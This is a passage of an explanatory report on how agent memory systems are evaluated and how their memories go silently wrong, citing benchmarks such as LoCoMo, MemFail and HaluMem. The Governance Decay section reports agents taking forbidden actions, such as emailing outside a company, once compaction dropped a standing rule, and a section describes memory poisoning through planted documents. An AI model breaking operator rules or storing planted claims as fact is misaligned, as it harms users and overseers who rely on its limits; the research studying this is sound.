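LLM judges mostly agree with one another. *DyadMem* (2026), a benchmark of how agents work with users over time, compared model rankings under three judges. The top seven models were the same under all three, and no model moved by more than three places. In *SubtleMemory* (2026), four judges marked 282 answers and all agreed on 92.2% of the labels. But judges can agree and still be wrong, particularly if they share a faulty answer key like the one in LoCoMo.

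In *Anatomy of Agentic Memory*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran six memory systems on LoCoMo and had GPT-4o-mini mark the answers under three sets of instructions, taken from the work on three of those systems: MAGMA, Nemori and SimpleMem. The bottom four systems ranked the same under all three sets, but MAGMA and Nemori, the top two, each came first under its own instructions. Jiang also helped to develop MAGMA.

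Changing the judge's instructions moved the scores much more than the ranks. On the same test, Nemori got 0.78 under its own instructions and 0.60 under MAGMA's, so its apparent error rate nearly doubled, from 22% to 40%. Because the order hardly changes, the scores can still help someone choose between products, but they are not a reliable guide to how often the agent will be wrong.

LLM judges are still better than the older method of counting the words an answer shares with the key. That method ranked SimpleMem above AMem, another of the six systems, although the judge scored AMem far higher under all three sets of instructions. AMem tends to paraphrase, which lowers its shared-word score even when the answer is correct.

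### Whether the test measures memory

Wang (2026), in *MemDelta*, ran tests on LongMemEval-S, changing one component at a time. GPT-4o-mini answered 2.2% of the questions correctly with no history, 3.2% with random passages from the history, and 47.2% with passages retrieved by similarity. This is good evidence that the questions require information from the history and that a system has to find the right part of it.

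When one memory product beats another, it can be hard to tell which component made the difference. Every system that searches by similarity needs an embedding model, which converts text into vectors. Wang compared Mem0 with plain retrieval of the original text on 88 questions, and Mem0 scored 72.7% to plain retrieval's 61.4%. This suggested that Mem0's method of extracting facts worked better. Wang then changed only the plain system's embedding model, replacing the small MiniLM with one from OpenAI. Plain retrieval rose to 73.9%, slightly ahead of Mem0.

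For example, when the question was about the length of a user's commute, MiniLM retrieved a passage from a different context that mentioned "an hour each way", and the model repeated it. The OpenAI embedding model found the passage with the correct answer, 45 minutes. Across all 500 questions, replacing MiniLM with the OpenAI model raised accuracy from 47.2% to 53.4%, a gain as large as many of those that developers attribute to a new design.

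Mem0 also needed more than 1,000 model calls and about two hours to process each history, while plain retrieval needed no calls and about a minute. Wang therefore tested Mem0 on only two of LongMemEval's six question types. Neither involves dates or facts that changed, where extracting facts could well help most. Another 12 runs failed and do not count in the score. With 88 questions, the difference between Mem0 and the better plain system could be around ten points in either direction. The experiment shows that an undisclosed component can reverse a comparison, but it is much weaker evidence of how good Mem0 is.

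*RAG in a Trenchcoat* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion with a deliberately simple system, BRIDGE, which writes a note on each block of conversation, searches the notes and the original text, and shows the results in chronological order. BRIDGE has no graph and no mechanism for marking old information as superseded, but its scores on LongMemEval-S and on the shortest BEAM conversations were within the margin of error of the best published systems that used the same answering model. When Liu and colleagues gave agents new tasks that depended on an earlier rule or habit but didn't mention it, performance differed clearly between designs, and none was best at everything. The standard tests measure retrieval, which is only one of the three stages of memory.

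Jiang and colleagues propose reporting the comparison with the full-history baseline as a single number, the context saturation gap:

Δ = score with the memory system − score with the full history

In the 2025 LoCoMo dispute, Δ was about −5 points for Mem0 and +2 for Zep.

### Whether the tested system is the one in use

The benefit of a memory system depends on the model that reads what it retrieves. Wang compared plain retrieval with the full-history baseline for three models:

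| Model | Questions | Retrieval | Full history |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 500 | 47.2% | 49.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100 | 56.0% | 70.0% |
| Claude Sonnet | 300 | 44.7% | 14.0% |

A developer who tested only with Gemini would conclude that retrieval loses information and that the model should read the full history, while one who tested only with Sonnet would conclude that retrieval is essential. With GPT-4o-mini, the difference is too small to matter. Sonnet did badly with the full history mainly because it answered 188 of the 300 questions by saying it had no such information, although the answer was in the text. When Wang cut the history to about 47,000 tokens, Sonnet's score from reading all of it rose to 38%, still below the 61% it got with retrieval on the same 100 questions.

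The rows are not strictly comparable because the three models did not all answer the same number of questions, and the first 100 questions cover only two types. But the choice of questions does not seem to explain the reversal. On 88 of those first 100, GPT-4o-mini scored 61.4% with retrieval and 60.2% with the full history, a difference of 1.2 points compared with Gemini's 14. A more serious limitation is that these models are old by the end of 2026. Newer ones may read 115,000 tokens without Sonnet's difficulty, and the ranking could change again.

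Jiang and colleagues tested two memory systems, Nemori and SimpleMem, with GPT-4o-mini and with Qwen-2.5-3B, a small open model. With Qwen, Nemori's score fell from 0.78 to 0.45 and SimpleMem's from 0.29 to 0.10, so Nemori still scored higher. Qwen also made formatting errors in 30% of Nemori's memory-writing operations, up from 18% with GPT-4o-mini. Jiang and colleagues warn that failed writes can damage the memory store while the agent continues to respond fluently. However, the software could recover from the errors counted here, so the error rates indicate a risk of damage but don't measure its extent.

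*SubtleMemory*, by contrast, tested six memory systems with four answering models on 315 questions and found very similar rankings across the models, with an average correlation of 0.945, where 1 means an identical order. The same three systems were the top three with every model. Rankings of memory systems may therefore transfer between strong models better than the choice between retrieval and the full history does. The error rate still needs to be measured separately for each model.

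Developers also change their memory software. Chhikara and colleagues described a system that consolidated its memories, whereas the version Mem0 promoted in April 2026 adds facts during extraction but never overwrites or deletes them. A score from 2025 therefore doesn't show how the newer design handles a change of address. OpenAI's three-way comparison covers only paying Plus and Pro subscribers. For free users, OpenAI cut the computing power that dreaming requires by a factor of about five, and it has not published separate scores for them.

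### Whether test histories resemble real ones

OpenAI describes its task as keeping memory accurate for hundreds of millions of users over several years. A LongMemEval-S history averages about 50 sessions, which someone who starts one chat a day would reach in about seven weeks. BEAM's longest conversations are much closer to years of use. Mem0's overall score drops sharply on them, but its score for following preferences stays around 90%.

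Whether a test includes changing facts may matter more than how long its conversations are. Zep criticised LoCoMo for having no questions about facts that are later updated, such as a user's job. LongMemEval and BEAM both have such questions, but Mem0 reports scores of 96.2% on LongMemEval's and 75.0% on BEAM's. The two percentages are not exactly equivalent because BEAM gives partial marks, but the gap is large enough that neither can be taken as a general measure of how well Mem0 keeps up with changes.

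Nearly all of these histories are synthetic. Wang notes that invented dialogue may share more words with the test questions than real conversation does, which would make retrieval look better than it is. But real histories could be easier in another respect, since people tend to repeat what matters to them, while a fact in a test often appears only once. None of the four companies has published a comparison of synthetic and real histories, which could show which effect is larger.

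### Whether average accuracy predicts costly failures

A benchmark gives the same mark for remembering a playlist's name as for remembering an allergy. If 2% of the questions concern safety, a system can get all of them wrong and still score 98%. An average score could still be a good guide to serious errors if they were a constant share of all errors, but no developer's figures break errors down by their consequences, so they don't show whether this is the case.

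Research on agents in general shows that an average success rate can also hide differences between tasks. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) cites an earlier benchmark, τ-bench, in which GPT-4o completed 61% of retail tasks on a single attempt but only 25% on all of eight attempts. If every task had the same 61% chance of success and attempts were independent, the figure for eight would be 2%. The actual figure is higher because the agent did some tasks dependably and repeatedly failed at others.

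Khanal and colleagues then ran their own study with ten open models and 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing. The shortest tasks would take a person under five minutes and the longest over two hours. Each model attempted each task three times with each of two kinds of agent software, which produced 23,392 completed runs. The average success rate on a single attempt fell from 76.3% on the shortest tasks to 52.1% on the longest.

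The study ranks models by their scores on short tasks (capability rank) and on the longest tasks (reliability rank), and finds that the two rankings differ. GLM-4.5 Air came first on short tasks with 94.9% but fourth on the longest with 66.7%. Qwen3 30B and Llama 3.3 70B scored about the same on short tasks (75.8% and 74.7%), but 34.3% and 54.5% on the longest. The changes in rank were limited, since the same four models led on both and the same two came last. Short tasks separated strong models from weak ones but were a poor guide for choosing between similar models. The study uses "reliability" to mean success on long tasks, which is narrower than consistency in deployment.

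One of the two kinds of agent software included a memory, and no model did better on the longer tasks with that software. Khanal and colleagues count six models as doing worse and four as unaffected. However, two of the six lost only 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, as did one of the four, so only four models clearly did worse. Kimi K2.5 lost the most, falling from 0.85 to 0.71.

The agent can write notes to a scratchpad, and the software inserts them into every later step of the same task, but each run starts in a fresh workspace without notes from earlier sessions. The losses are probably due to overhead, since writing notes takes steps and rereading them uses up a limited token budget. The result is a reason not to assume that any memory helps an agent, but it is not evidence about whether stored facts are still correct months later.

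### Why developers publish recall scores

Recall tests are convenient because the questions and answers already exist, a model does the marking, and the result is one number that customers can compare with a competitor's. Mem0 claims the highest published accuracy on LongMemEval and LoCoMo as one of the reasons to choose its product. In 2025 Zep called LoCoMo flawed and preferred LongMemEval, but its current page for customers considering Mem0 puts Zep's LoCoMo score of 94.7% first. Because LoCoMo's answer key contains errors, a perfect system marked strictly against it would score 93.6%, which is lower than the score Zep reports.

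Evidence that an agent's memory is reliable takes months to collect. A developer has to keep the same memory stores running, test them repeatedly, and compare the results with what users actually said, which requires access to private conversations. Each new version of the model or the memory software means repeating part of this work. An honest error rate from real use would also be awkward to advertise, because it would look bad next to a rival's 95% on a benchmark.

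Cost is a weaker excuse for not repeating runs. Khanal and colleagues estimate that their whole study cost $80 to $120. Building memory stores costs more. Wang's figure is at least $0.50 and two hours per history, so processing LongMemEval-S once with Mem0 would take about $250 and 1,000 hours of machine time. Several histories can be processed in parallel, and once the stores exist, asking the same questions again costs little. A company that sells memory systems could afford to do this many times and publish the spread of scores.

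### The developers' case

The developers can fairly reply that they measure progress and that it is large. A company that runs the same private test on successive versions avoids many of the problems of comparing products, because faults in the test largely cancel out. If OpenAI used the same test each time, its gains of 15 to 23 points in a year are too big to dismiss as noise, unless it used very few prompts. Its scores are also lower than those Mem0 and Zep advertise, which suggests that OpenAI did not pick an easy test to get high scores.

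Unlike LoCoMo, OpenAI's tests also explicitly cover stale memory. They use time-sensitive prompts to check whether ChatGPT responds correctly after a trip has ended or a date has passed. Scoring this gives a developer a reason to improve it.

Finally, the companies can see how people use memory. OpenAI developed its new system in response to problems it saw among ChatGPT users, and no outside researcher has comparable data. ChatGPT's memory summary lets users correct an entry or ask ChatGPT not to mention it again, and those corrections could show which kinds of memory go wrong and for whom. They would miss errors that users never notice, so a low correction rate would not prove that the memory is accurate. OpenAI has not published the rate. It could release it, along with the number of prompts, the answering model and the marking method behind the June results, without exposing anyone's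 conversations.

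## What counts as silent memory corruption

Silent memory corruption is a mismatch between what an agent's memory supplies and what the record supports, with no sign of it to the agent, the user or the operator. The record is the original conversations, files and emails that the agent has read, including who said what and when, not the entries that the memory system made from them. For example, there is a mismatch if a user said "I am allergic to peanuts" and the agent works from the entry "User avoids nuts". The mismatch is silent if nothing on the screen or in the logs reveals it, so nobody has a reason to correct it.

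### Where the phrase comes from

Computer engineers have long used "silent data corruption" for undetected errors in hardware and storage. The abstract of a conference panel, *Silent data corruption myth or reality* (2008), describes it as a system giving the user incorrect data without triggering an error. An operator knows to look for a fault after a crash, but not after a silently wrong result, because it looks like any other.

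*Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues, 2021) describes an example from Facebook's data centres. One processor core calculated the whole-number part of 1.1 to the power of 53 as 0 instead of 156, although it got the 52nd power right. Software that used this function to work out file sizes got a size of zero for some files, so it did not write them to the database. The files went missing, but the machine's logs showed nothing wrong. Facebook found hundreds of faulty processors by testing hundreds of thousands of machines.

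"Silent memory corruption" is still mainly a hardware term. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) cites a report from Google that silent data corruption disrupted the training of Gemini models about every one to two weeks.

In Computer Architecture Today, Dimitris Gizopoulos, a professor of computer architecture, writes that a result should ideally be correct or "incorrect but known to be so". The same standard suits an agent's memory. Gizopoulos also points out that nobody knows how often chips make silent errors, because errors that leave no trace are not counted. The rate of silent errors in agents' memory is unknown for the same reason.

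The comparison with hardware is limited, though, because a memory system changes text on purpose when it summarises a conversation. A storage system can detect changes to a file with a checksum, a short number computed from the file's contents. A checksum on the summary "User avoids nuts" would confirm that the file still contains those words, but not that they match what the user said.

Researchers do not yet agree on what to call these errors in agents. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses "memory corruption" broadly enough to include changes in meaning that build up as a system summarises its own summaries. *TRUSTMEM* (2026) uses "corruption" only for distorted facts and counts omissions and hallucinations separately. A definition based on what the memory supplies covers all of these errors, as long as nothing reveals them.

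### What the record supports

*Memory Is a Derivation* (Liu and Zhao, 2026) treats a memory as a conclusion that has to follow from earlier interactions. Its example is "The user moved to Boston because of the new job". The history has to show that the user moved, that they got the job, and that the job was the reason for the move. If a conversation establishes the move and the job but not the reason, the memory is unsupported even though both facts in it are true.

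Checkers can also easily see a mismatch where there is none. Some memory systems attach citations to each entry, and a checker who reads only the cited passages may miss support elsewhere. Liu and Zhao searched more of the earlier history and found support for nearly 60% of the memories that had looked unsupported from their citations alone.

Liu and Zhao judge a memory by the history available when the system wrote it. That is the right standard for the write stage, but later messages can change what the history supports. If a user mentions in June that they have moved from Leeds to York, a memory that an agent uses to place an order in September should be judged by the history up to September.

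The definition refers to what the memory supplies because the stored text can be intact while the model receives the wrong entries. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested such faults in *Governance-State Corruption in Long-Term Memory for LLM Agents* by leaving the stored text alone and altering the control information that determines which entries reach the model. In 96% of 2,080 test pairs, the fault changed what the model would receive. The researchers introduced the faults themselves, so the figure doesn't measure how often they occur in practice. Reading the stored text is not a sufficient check for such faults, because the store could contain both of the user's addresses word for word but lack the mark showing that the Leeds one is out of date.

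### When nothing signals the error

An agent can sometimes recognise bad material without help. *Can an LLM dream?* (Zou, 2026) describes an experiment in which an agent running on Claude Opus 5.5 rewrote its memory each night from the day's conversations, for ten simulated days. Before each rewrite, Zou corrupted part of the transcript, in some runs with text from *Moby-Dick* and in others with plausible wrong details, such as "cherries" in place of "peaches". The agent's instructions did not mention that the transcript might be corrupted.

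When 40% of the messages contained text from *Moby-Dick*, the agent's memory after nine nights held 112 notes marking content as corrupted and no text from the novel. When 40% contained plausible wrong details instead, it held only one such note, and the agent had stored the wrong details as fact. Each test was run only once, but the difference is too large for chance alone to explain. Text from a novel is visibly out of place, but nothing in the sentence "User lives in York" shows that the user actually lives in Leeds.

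The agent in this experiment was often faithful to the transcript it received but not to the original conversation, which it never saw. A check that compares memory with the memory system's input would therefore have missed many of the errors.

### Failures that look similar

Suppose the memory system has lost the user's peanut allergy. If the user asks "What am I allergic to?" and the agent replies that it has no record of any allergies, the user can tell that the memory has failed and repeat the information. This is forgetting followed by abstention. It happened in two of Zou's runs, where the corruption hit a message containing a list and the agent later said it had no record of the list. A different request can make the same loss silent. If the user asks for Thai food, the agent may order satay without mentioning that it has no record of any allergies.

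An agent can also invent something when it answers, even if its store is intact. Suppose the allergy entry is correct and the model receives it, but the model writes "You told me you can't eat shellfish." The user sees a confident false statement about the past, just as with a corrupted memory. Editing the store would not help, because the entry is already correct, and the next answer may well be right. A developer can tell the two errors apart by comparing the answer with the entries the model received. If the system then saves the shellfish remark as a fact about the user, the store now contains a corrupted memory.

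Staleness and poisoning are causes of a mismatch, which may or may not be silent. A stale memory was true when the system stored it but no longer is. If the user has mentioned moving to York and the agent still uses a Leeds address without comment, the corruption is silent. If the agent says "I have a Leeds address from March. Is that still right?", the memory is stale, but the agent has warned the user. If the user moved without telling the agent, the memory still matches the record, but both are out of date.

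Poisoning means that someone deliberately gets false information into an agent's memory, for example through a document the agent reads. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) warns that memory can become "silently authoritative" when a system later reuses such content as legitimate knowledge, but does not estimate how often this happens. Poisoning causes silent corruption if the memory presents the planted claim as an established fact or as the user's own words. An entry that reads "a web page claimed this" is faithful to the record even though the claim is false. If the software flags or blocks the entry, the attack is not silent.

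Silent memory corruption can be deliberate or accidental. An agent that mistakes a colleague's honest email for the user's own opinion stores the same kind of false entry as an agent deceived by an attacker. Intention still matters for defence, because an attacker can choose a falsehood that is hard to notice.

### Hard cases

*Your Chatbot Has a Long Memory. That Isn't Always a Good Thing*, a Wall Street Journal article in Hindustan Times, gives two hypothetical examples that are useful test cases. In one, a parent asks a chatbot about a child's ADHD symptoms. Weeks later, the parent asks for productivity advice, and the chatbot tailors it to attention difficulties it assumes the parent has. If the parent said the first question was about a child, this is clearly silent corruption, because the memory attaches the symptoms to the wrong person and, as the article notes, chatbots don't flag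 which memories they are using.

A shared account makes attribution harder. For example, one person polishes a résumé, and another later gets advice about a job search. The record may not show that two people were typing, so it supports at most the conclusion that someone using the account was working on a résumé.

In the other example, a user mentioned training for a marathon six months ago, then tore a knee ligament and never told the chatbot, which goes on suggesting meals and exercise for a very active person. The advice is bad, but no memory system could have recorded the injury. The memory "In March, the user was training for a marathon" would match the record, whereas "User is training for a marathon" is a claim about today that a six-month-old remark does not support. The corruption in the second version is the missing date, which would have given the agent a reason to ask.

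The article's real users had different problems. Brian Del Rosario, a software engineer in Utah, had told a chatbot about his wife and children. After he and his wife separated, he had to tell the chatbot so that it would leave her out of a trip. It then brought up the divorce when he asked for help with his schedule or complained about work. It also brought up his wish to lose weight when he wanted restaurant recommendations on holiday. Mike Taylor, a British consultant living in New Jersey, got a recommendation for a "proper pint" when he wanted an American dive bar.

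These memories were largely true, and both men could see what had gone wrong. The chatbot overused correct information, which is a failure at the use stage. Most cases in the press are probably like this, because people can only complain to a journalist about errors they have noticed. Such reports are good evidence that memory can annoy people, but they reveal almost nothing about how often it is silently wrong.

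Memory can be silently corrupted even when every entry in the store is correct, because the search index may have stopped working. Helwig (2026), in *Memory as Infrastructure*, uses the term "silent memory death" for an index or related component that stops working while everyone keeps trusting the memory. The agent still answers fluently, but without anything it was supposed to remember. This counts as silent corruption because the allergy is in the store but never reaches the agent. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) reports a similar fault in which one part of the software never saved any memories, so the store stayed empty, and nobody saw an error. The paper recommends checking that the number of entries grows.

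An error can be silent for one person but not for another, as Helwig's own software shows. When its similarity search fails, it searches by keyword instead and logs the failure. The operator can find out from the log, but a user who gets a worse answer in the meantime may not know that anything failed. The log helps that user only if someone reads it in time.

The last hard case is a guess stored as a preference. A ChatGPT user wrote "Give me bands like Nirvana", and ChatGPT saved "User likes Nirvana." The guess is reasonable and may well be true, but the user could have been buying a present or making a playlist for a party. Calling every sensible inference corruption would make the term useless. Still, this entry is a mild mismatch, because an agent that later reads it cannot tell that it was an inference, and "User asked for bands like Nirvana" would have been just as useful and fully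 supported.

### What ChatGPT saved about 80 users

The Nirvana entry comes from *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which studied 2,050 memory entries from donated ChatGPT histories. The 80 donors were all regular users with at least 100 conversations each, and 65 of them had memory entries.

ChatGPT created 96% of the entries without a request from the user. The researchers identified requests by looking for words such as "remember" and "store", so they may have missed a few. An unrequested entry may be correct, but the user has less reason to check it, so any error in it is more likely to go unnoticed.

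Dash and colleagues also calculated what fraction of the words in each memory appeared in the user's history. The average was 84%, or 47% when they compared the memory with only the message that triggered it. The study reports this result as about 84% of entries being directly grounded in what users had said, and Mint and others have repeated it as the share of entries that the researchers could trace to users' words, but word overlap is a looser measure than that.

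Shared words are weak evidence of accuracy. Suppose a user writes "My daughter is allergic to peanuts" and the system saves "User is allergic to peanuts". Four of the five words match. The calculation also counted matches with earlier memories, many of which contain the word "user", so the false entry could easily score 100%. An earlier false memory could likewise make a later one look well grounded.

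The remaining 16% is therefore not an error rate. It may include accurate paraphrases, such as "vegetarian" for someone who wrote "I don't eat meat", details from uploaded files, reasonable inferences and real mistakes. It might not include mistakes that the system assembled from the user's own words, like the one about the daughter.

In a second measurement, which comes closer to the question, GPT-4o rated how well each memory followed from the user's history. It rated 77% as stated or paraphrased, 14% as logically inferred, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. The two lowest ratings cover about 185 of the 2,050 entries. Some of those entries were probably correct. In one example, a user uploaded a file and asked for a cover letter, and ChatGPT saved the user's name. GPT-4o rated the name as unsupported because it did not have the file. GPT-4o may also have missed some errors, since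 the researchers checked only a sample of 50 by hand. The ratings suggest that most entries had a basis in the conversations and that up to about one in ten needed a closer look. The study did not test whether the entries stayed true or how ChatGPT used them.

Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, found a similar share of unrequested entries, over 95%, in a larger set of 7,051 entries from 766 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. They also describe ChatGPT recording passing symptoms that users asked about as lasting traits, as in "User experiences a persistent dry cough". In their own trial of the feature, the "memory updated" notice did not always appear when ChatGPT saved something.

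Both studies cover entries made by ChatGPT's older saved-memory tool. Zaman and Hoque collected their data in February 2026, and OpenAI released the current version of its dreaming system in June. The new system could correct some of these errors by comparing conversations, or make more of them by drawing more inferences, so the studies' percentages cannot be applied to it.

### Altering an agent's notes

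Whether anyone can detect a false memory depends on what else is available to compare it with. *Don't Lose the Thread* (Zhu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) shows this with an agent that researches difficult questions on the web. As it works, the agent writes its plan and the facts it has verified into a set of notes. When the conversation becomes cluttered, it can clear the history and continue from the notes alone. The researchers took runs that had otherwise succeeded and altered the notes by hand at different points.

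| When the researchers altered the notes | What the agent did | Evidence left in the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Just after it wrote its plan | Followed the altered plan to the end | None gathered yet |
| Several steps after it established a fact | Often noticed the error | Search results and web pages |
| After it cleared its history | Never recovered | None |

Zhu and colleagues do not report how many times they tried each alteration, so "often" and "never" are not backed by counts. The notes also served a single task and were not a long-term memory. Even so, an agent that has just cleared its history is in much the same position as one that starts a new session with only its stored memories.

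An agent can catch a false note only if it has other evidence that conflicts with the note. If a web page in the conversation gives a company's founding year as 1897 and the note says 1899, the agent can see the conflict. Once the page is gone, the agent has only the note, and 1899 is as plausible as 1897. More reasoning does not help, because it starts from the same false year. An altered plan is also hard to spot, even with the user's question still in view, because many different plans would fit that question.

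Checking requires keeping the evidence, but keeping it is not always enough. In Zou's experiment, some answers appeared in several messages, and the corruption changed only some of those messages. The agent still had a correct version during the rewrite, yet it later answered only 40% of those questions correctly, compared with 75% without corruption.

Zhu and colleagues describe errors after a reset as undetectable in principle. That is slightly too strong for public facts, such as a founding year, because the agent might happen to search for them again. They suggest storing a pointer to the evidence with each fact, so that the agent can deliberately fetch the evidence and check. A pointer to a web page works as long as the page exists. For a remark such as "I am allergic to peanuts", the pointer has to lead to the original conversation. If the system has deleted that conversation, the agent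 can only check by asking the user.

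## Errors made when memories are written and rewritten

A memory system has to select what to keep before anyone knows what the user will ask. Suppose a user says, "I'm deathly allergic to peanuts, so my sister brings an EpiPen to family dinners." A later task might depend on the allergy, its severity, the sister or the dinners. If the system stores only "User is allergic to peanuts", the agent cannot recover the other details later. A background rewrite selects what to keep again, often from only that short record.

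### How records go wrong

The short record omits the word "deathly". Without it, the agent might avoid peanut dishes but still choose a restaurant that fries in peanut oil. Conditions, numbers and degrees are easy to lose because a sentence still reads well without them. *MemFail* (Garg, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an invented character, Thorne, who starts building clockwork automatons only when his motivation is at least 8 out of 10. The memory system recorded that he builds them and that he keeps a motivation chart, but not the threshold. When a question put his motivation at 5, the model hedged, although the right answer was no. A check for false statements would have passed both records, because neither contained one.

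Systems also merge memories that should stay separate. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that turn their experience of tasks into written lessons. In a simulated household, the rewritten lessons had lost the conditions under which each applied, so lessons about moving an object interfered with those about cleaning an object before moving it.

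A memory system can record something the assistant said as if the user had said it. *HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the assistant tells a user that it remembers how their friends Linda and Mark supported them. The user thanks it but refers to "Linda and Joseph". The system still records Mark as the friend.

A system can treat compatible facts as contradictions. A new home address usually replaces the old one, but someone who likes pizza can also like burgers. If the system replaces the older fact in both cases, it deletes a true preference.

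### Finding the stage that failed

An ordinary benchmark shows that an answer is wrong but not where the error arose. MemFail separates retrieval from the write stage, which it splits into summarisation, which shortens a conversation, and storage, which combines the summary with existing memories. Garg and colleagues tested four systems, none of them their own. Mem0 extracts short facts, AMem writes longer linked notes, StructMem builds a graph, and SimpleMem compresses and filters text.

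The benchmark has five datasets, all generated by language models and checked by hand:

| Dataset | Questions | What the agent has to remember | Main source of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional-Facts (Easy) | 100 | A habit and its condition, given in one sentence | Summarisation |
| Conditional-Facts (Hard) | 100 | A habit and its condition, spread over three sentences | Summarisation |
| Coexisting-Facts | 100 | Two to five compatible preferences from separate conversations | Retrieval |
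| Persona-Retrieval | 300 | Details about one person, without applying them to another | Summarisation, but storage for Mem0 |
| Long-Hop | 92 | A chain of two to four linked facts from separate conversations | Retrieval |

GPT-5-mini answers the questions and also acts as the judge. For each fact that an answer needs, the judge makes four checks in order and stops at the first failure:

1. Is there any trace of the fact in the store? If not, it is a storage error.
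2. Does the record keep the critical details? If not, it is a summary error.
3. Did the system retrieve the record? If not, it is a retrieval error.
4. Did the answering model use the record correctly? If not, it is a reasoning error.

Because the checks run in order, a record that has lost its condition counts as a summary error even if the system would also have failed to retrieve it, so the counts may understate failures at later stages. The first check accepts a fact attached to the wrong person, so wrong attribution also counts as a summary error.

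Garg and colleagues compared the judge with human markers on 100 examples. It marked 98% of the answers correctly and assigned the right error type in 98.4% of 364 classifications. All six disagreements were between neighbouring categories. The sample contained no reasoning errors, so it doesn't show how well the judge recognises them. Storage and summary errors can also be hard to tell apart. In one of the paper's examples, a pet watches birds only from the kitchen windowsill, but the fact was recorded as the pet often watching them there. Garg and colleagues call this a storage error, although part of the fact was clearly stored.

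No system did well on everything. StructMem was strong on most tasks, including the chains of linked facts, but did very badly on Coexisting-Facts, where Mem0 was strong. On Coexisting-Facts, the systems usually stored all the preferences but failed to retrieve the whole set. Overwriting compatible preferences, which Garg and colleagues designed the task partly to provoke, was a smaller problem. Mem0 was the only system with many storage errors, mostly on the long personal profiles, where its model recorded some details and skipped others.

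Retrieving up to 20 records instead of 5 helped on Coexisting-Facts. It made little difference where summarisation was the problem, as expected, since a threshold missing from the store cannot be retrieved. Retrieving more records also caused a new error. When a question named someone absent from the agent's memory, the answering model sometimes reported having no information about that person and then gave an answer based on another person's habits.

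Using a stronger model to write and organise the records generally did not help either, and on some tasks it lowered accuracy by producing wordier records. Garg and colleagues conclude that the design of these systems limits them more than the model's intelligence does. Their evidence does not fully support this, because several of the models they tried were small, such as GPT-4.1-mini and Haiku 4.5, and much stronger ones are now available. But Zhang and colleagues saw something similar with more capable models. They let a coding agent manage its own lessons while it worked through a series of ARC-AGI grid puzzles. With GPT-5.5, accuracy was 78% without memory, rose to 80% with it, and then fell to 68% by step 400. With Claude Sonnet 5, accuracy started at 40%, peaked at 58% and ended at 48%, so the memory still helped in that case.

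### Facts left out and facts nobody stated

MemFail's texts are short and its rules are deliberately odd. HaluMem uses long conversations between an assistant and 20 invented users, with about 160,000 tokens per user, and checks what the system has stored after each session. Its answer key lists 14,948 memories that a system should have recorded. Human checkers rated about 96% of a large sample of the memories and questions as correct. GPT-4o compares each system's records with the answer key.

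| System | Expected facts stored | Stored entries that were accurate | Assistant's false statements stored | Updates made correctly | Updates missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemOS | 74% | 60% | 55% | 62% | 37% |
| Mem0 | 43% | 61% | 43% | 26% | 74% |
| Supermemory | 42% | 61% | 48% | 16% | 82% |
| Memobase | 15% | 32% | 19% | 5% | 94% |
| Zep | not measured | not measured | not measured | 47% | 52% |

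HaluMem has several authors who also developed MemOS, which has the best results for storing and updating facts. This is a reason to be cautious about the ranking, but there is less reason to be cautious about the general level of error, since MemOS itself does poorly in places.

The third column measures the kind of mistake made with Linda and Mark. During the conversations, the assistant mentions false details that resemble true ones, and the user does not confirm them. MemOS stored more than half of these details as memories. Memobase stored only a fifth, but it also missed most of what it should have recorded. Saving less of a conversation keeps out more of the assistant's mistakes but also loses more of the user's facts.

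Many updates failed because the system had never stored the original fact. If it didn't record that a user's health was "good", it has nothing to change when the user says it is now "poor". The share of updates that were wrong rather than missing, about 1% or less, is misleadingly low because the systems made so few updates. Memobase made 5.2% of the updates correctly and 0.55% wrongly, so about one in ten of the updates it made was wrong. The test also checks only the ten most relevant records for each update, so it may count some updates as missed when they were further down the list.

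The accuracy of the answers followed the same pattern, with MemOS answering 67% of the questions correctly and Memobase 35%. When Chen and colleagues added unrelated conversations to bring each history to a million tokens, Mem0 stored only 3% of the expected facts and its accuracy fell from 53% to 28%. These results are for the 2025 versions of the systems.

### Standing instructions that disappear

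Users and companies also give agents rules that apply to all later tasks, such as never sending email outside the company. When a conversation nears the limit of the context window, the agent's software replaces the older part with a summary, a step called compaction. The summary is meant to keep the current task going, so it may omit an old rule that seems unrelated to that task.

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) measured the effect with seven models and nine rules. In each run, the agent received a rule, worked through a long series of harmless tasks and then got a request that would break the rule. A program checked the resulting action, for example by looking at the recipient's address, so the result did not depend on an LLM judge. No model broke a rule when the full history was in context. After one round of compaction, the models broke the rule in 30% of runs, ranging from 0% for GLM-5.1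 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. When given no rule, the models took the forbidden action in 47% of runs.

The agents never broke the rule in the 90 cases where the summary kept it, but broke it in 38% of the 315 cases where it was missing. In some of those cases, planted text encouraged the loss. An experiment with GLM-5.1 is better evidence that the missing rule caused the violations. A summary without the rule led to violations in 60% of runs, and restoring the rule to the same summary brought them back to zero. The model that wrote the summary also mattered more than the one that acted on it. GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 7% of runs with its own summaries and in 53% with DeepSeek's.

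Violations rose by 50 percentage points for company-specific rules such as a spending limit, but by only 6 for general safety norms such as not deleting a production database, which models tend to follow without a reminder. A test that used only general norms would therefore miss most of the increase. With repeated compaction, violations rose from 0% to 78% over four rounds.

Chen deliberately used short summaries, and the size of the effect depends on their length. The violation rate was 7% with a limit of 300 words and 28% with a limit of 15. The experiments also took place within single sessions, but the same risk arises each time a system condenses the rewritten notes that make up its long-term memory.

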